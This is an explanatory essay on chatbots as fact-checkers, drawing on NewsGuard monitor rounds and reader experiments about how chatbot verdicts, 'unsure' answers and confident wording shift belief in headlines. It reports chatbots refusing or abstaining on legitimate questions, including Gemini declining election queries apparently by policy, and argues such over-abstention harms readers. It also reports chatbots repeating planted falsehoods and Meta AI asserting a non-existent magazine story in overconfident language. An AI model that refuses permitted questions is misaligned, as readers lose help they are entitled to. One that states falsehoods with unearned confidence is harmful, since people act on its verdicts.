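NewsGuard has run its own monitor since July 2024. It presents the leading chatbots with provably false claims in neutral, leading and malicious wordings, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes. The figures below come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* for the first round, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) for both Augusts, and two monthly NewsGuard reports, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-responses.

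| Round | Repeated the falsehood | Non-response | Debunked | Falsehoods among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard concludes that the rate of false information nearly doubled between the two Augusts. It blames web search, which let the chatbots answer questions they used to decline but exposed them to sites that propagandists had filled with falsehoods.

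Non-responses have clearly disappeared, but the rise in falsehoods is less clear, because August 2024 has the lowest rate in the table and the rate jumped from 20% to 35% in a single month of 2025. Recent rounds use only ten claims, so one or two hard ones can change the result a lot. Among the answers the chatbots gave, the share of falsehoods shows no steady trend.

Whether readers gained depends on the starting month and on how much harm an error does. Between the two Augusts, the chatbots gave 14 more debunks and 17 more falsehoods per hundred questions. That is a net loss unless a falsehood does less harm than a debunk does good. From July 2024 to the second August, they gave 24 more debunks and only 5 more falsehoods.

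NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* also treats caution as failure. It gives a chatbot that says it lacks the context to judge the same "non-response" score as one that refuses the question. Some of the early non-responses were certainly refusals. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that, before the British election of July 2024, Gemini often declined questions that ChatGPT-4o answered. Gemini's refusals look more like company policy than doubt about the evidence.

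NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims in January 2026. This result is close to NPR's, although it sounds much worse. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation even if it adds a warning, and about a quarter of the answers in NPR's test also fell short of a debunk.

### What readers do with a verdict

A wrong verdict does harm only if people act on it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this before their PolitiFact evaluation. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked one group whether each was accurate and another whether they would share it. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, which had judged the headlines as follows:

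| Headlines | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The measure of success was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.77.

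The second effect is based on only two headlines, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points, so it is better read as a warning than as a precise estimate.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. DeVerna and colleagues added that condition in 2024, a year after the other conditions, and its checks gave the correct verdict on every headline. Most of the gain came from stronger belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true ones. The comparison therefore shows the harm of abstaining on true news at least as much as a preference for human checkers.

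### Why "undecided" is not neutral

An undecided verdict tells a reader something if the checker abstains more often on true claims than on false ones, or the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, with $u$ for an undecided verdict:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid u)}{P(\text{false} \mid u)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(u \mid \text{true})}{P(u \mid \text{false})}$$

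An "unsure" verdict is neutral only when the last fraction is 1. In this experiment it was 0.65 divided by 0.10, or 6.5. A reader who knew these rates and thought a headline was as likely to be true as false should have become 87% sure it was true after seeing "unsure".

The participants probably didn't reason this way, since belief in the true headlines marked unsure did not rise significantly. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's unsure replies often began by calling the story possible, and a reader may remember that but forget that ChatGPT then admitted it didn't know.

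*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closest to a replication with a current system. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each, and rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. Participants used both in the first study and chose one in the second. The table gives the average change in trust.

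| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Calling a true headline false did harm here too, and the harm was about as large as the benefit of confirming a true headline. The chatbot's politics made little difference. No participants rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of each change may come from rating them a second time.

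The undecided verdict, however, now mostly lowered trust. ChatGPT 3.5 often had no information because the event was too recent for its training, whereas a chatbot that has searched the news and found no confirmation gives the reader some reason to think the story is invented. This inference is wrong for a true story that reporters haven't covered yet, and the fall of 0.63 in the first study shows the possible harm. A system could limit that harm by saying whether it abstained because it found nothing, because its sources conflict, or because the event is only an hour old.

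People also find it hard to judge a claim unverifiable themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants who checked claims against data rated their confidence at 6.6 out of 7 when they verified a claim and 4.8 when they called one unverifiable.

### Confident wording

Readers can also judge an answer by how confident it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and to express their confidence in each answer with a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, as were 39% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but how sure the Llama models sounded was almost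 unrelated to their accuracy.

They then showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. They hid the answer to isolate the effect of the wording. People relied heavily on confident openings in every language, and less on hedged ones. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese.

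Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements, with no marker of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. Most fact-checks are plain statements. A chatbot that writes "This is false" without qualification gets the most trust, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

A hedge also does little good if it comes too late. In NPR's test, Meta AI said the magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such story. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

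### Who pays for which mistake

Overcommitment harms readers most when a model calls a true story false, because both experiments show that people then give up a correct belief. Over-abstention is more harmful than it seems, because people especially need help with true news. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a review of 67 experimental articles in which people recognised true news less well than false news, and notes that confirming accurate content strengthens belief in it. Telling readers to search for themselves instead is risky. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

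When a platform relies on a chatbot's verdicts, either mistake can reach many users. He and colleagues found that their chatbots were highly consistent, giving nearly the same verdict each time someone asked about a headline. If the verdict on a story is wrong, most of the thousands of users who ask about it will therefore get the same error, whereas the errors in thousands of separate guesses would partly cancel out. This strengthens the case for a high penalty on a platform's wrong verdicts. But if a platform labels only the clearest falsehoods, readers may assume that a false post without a label is true.

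A professional fact-checker who reviews every verdict can use a bolder model, since even a wrong verdict may come with a useful link. Using a bolder model is dangerous when its verdicts determine which claims a person looks at. A newsroom that dropped every image Grok labeled real would have missed the fake picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances that Full Fact later debunked.

Chatbots also depend on these professionals. Grok cited Full Fact's article when it corrected itself about the ambulances. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots told to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, and the team says the instruction helped. Social media companies have meanwhile been moving away from human fact-checkers and towards chatbots. If fewer people publish checks as a result, chatbots will have fewer to draw on when new false stories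 appear.
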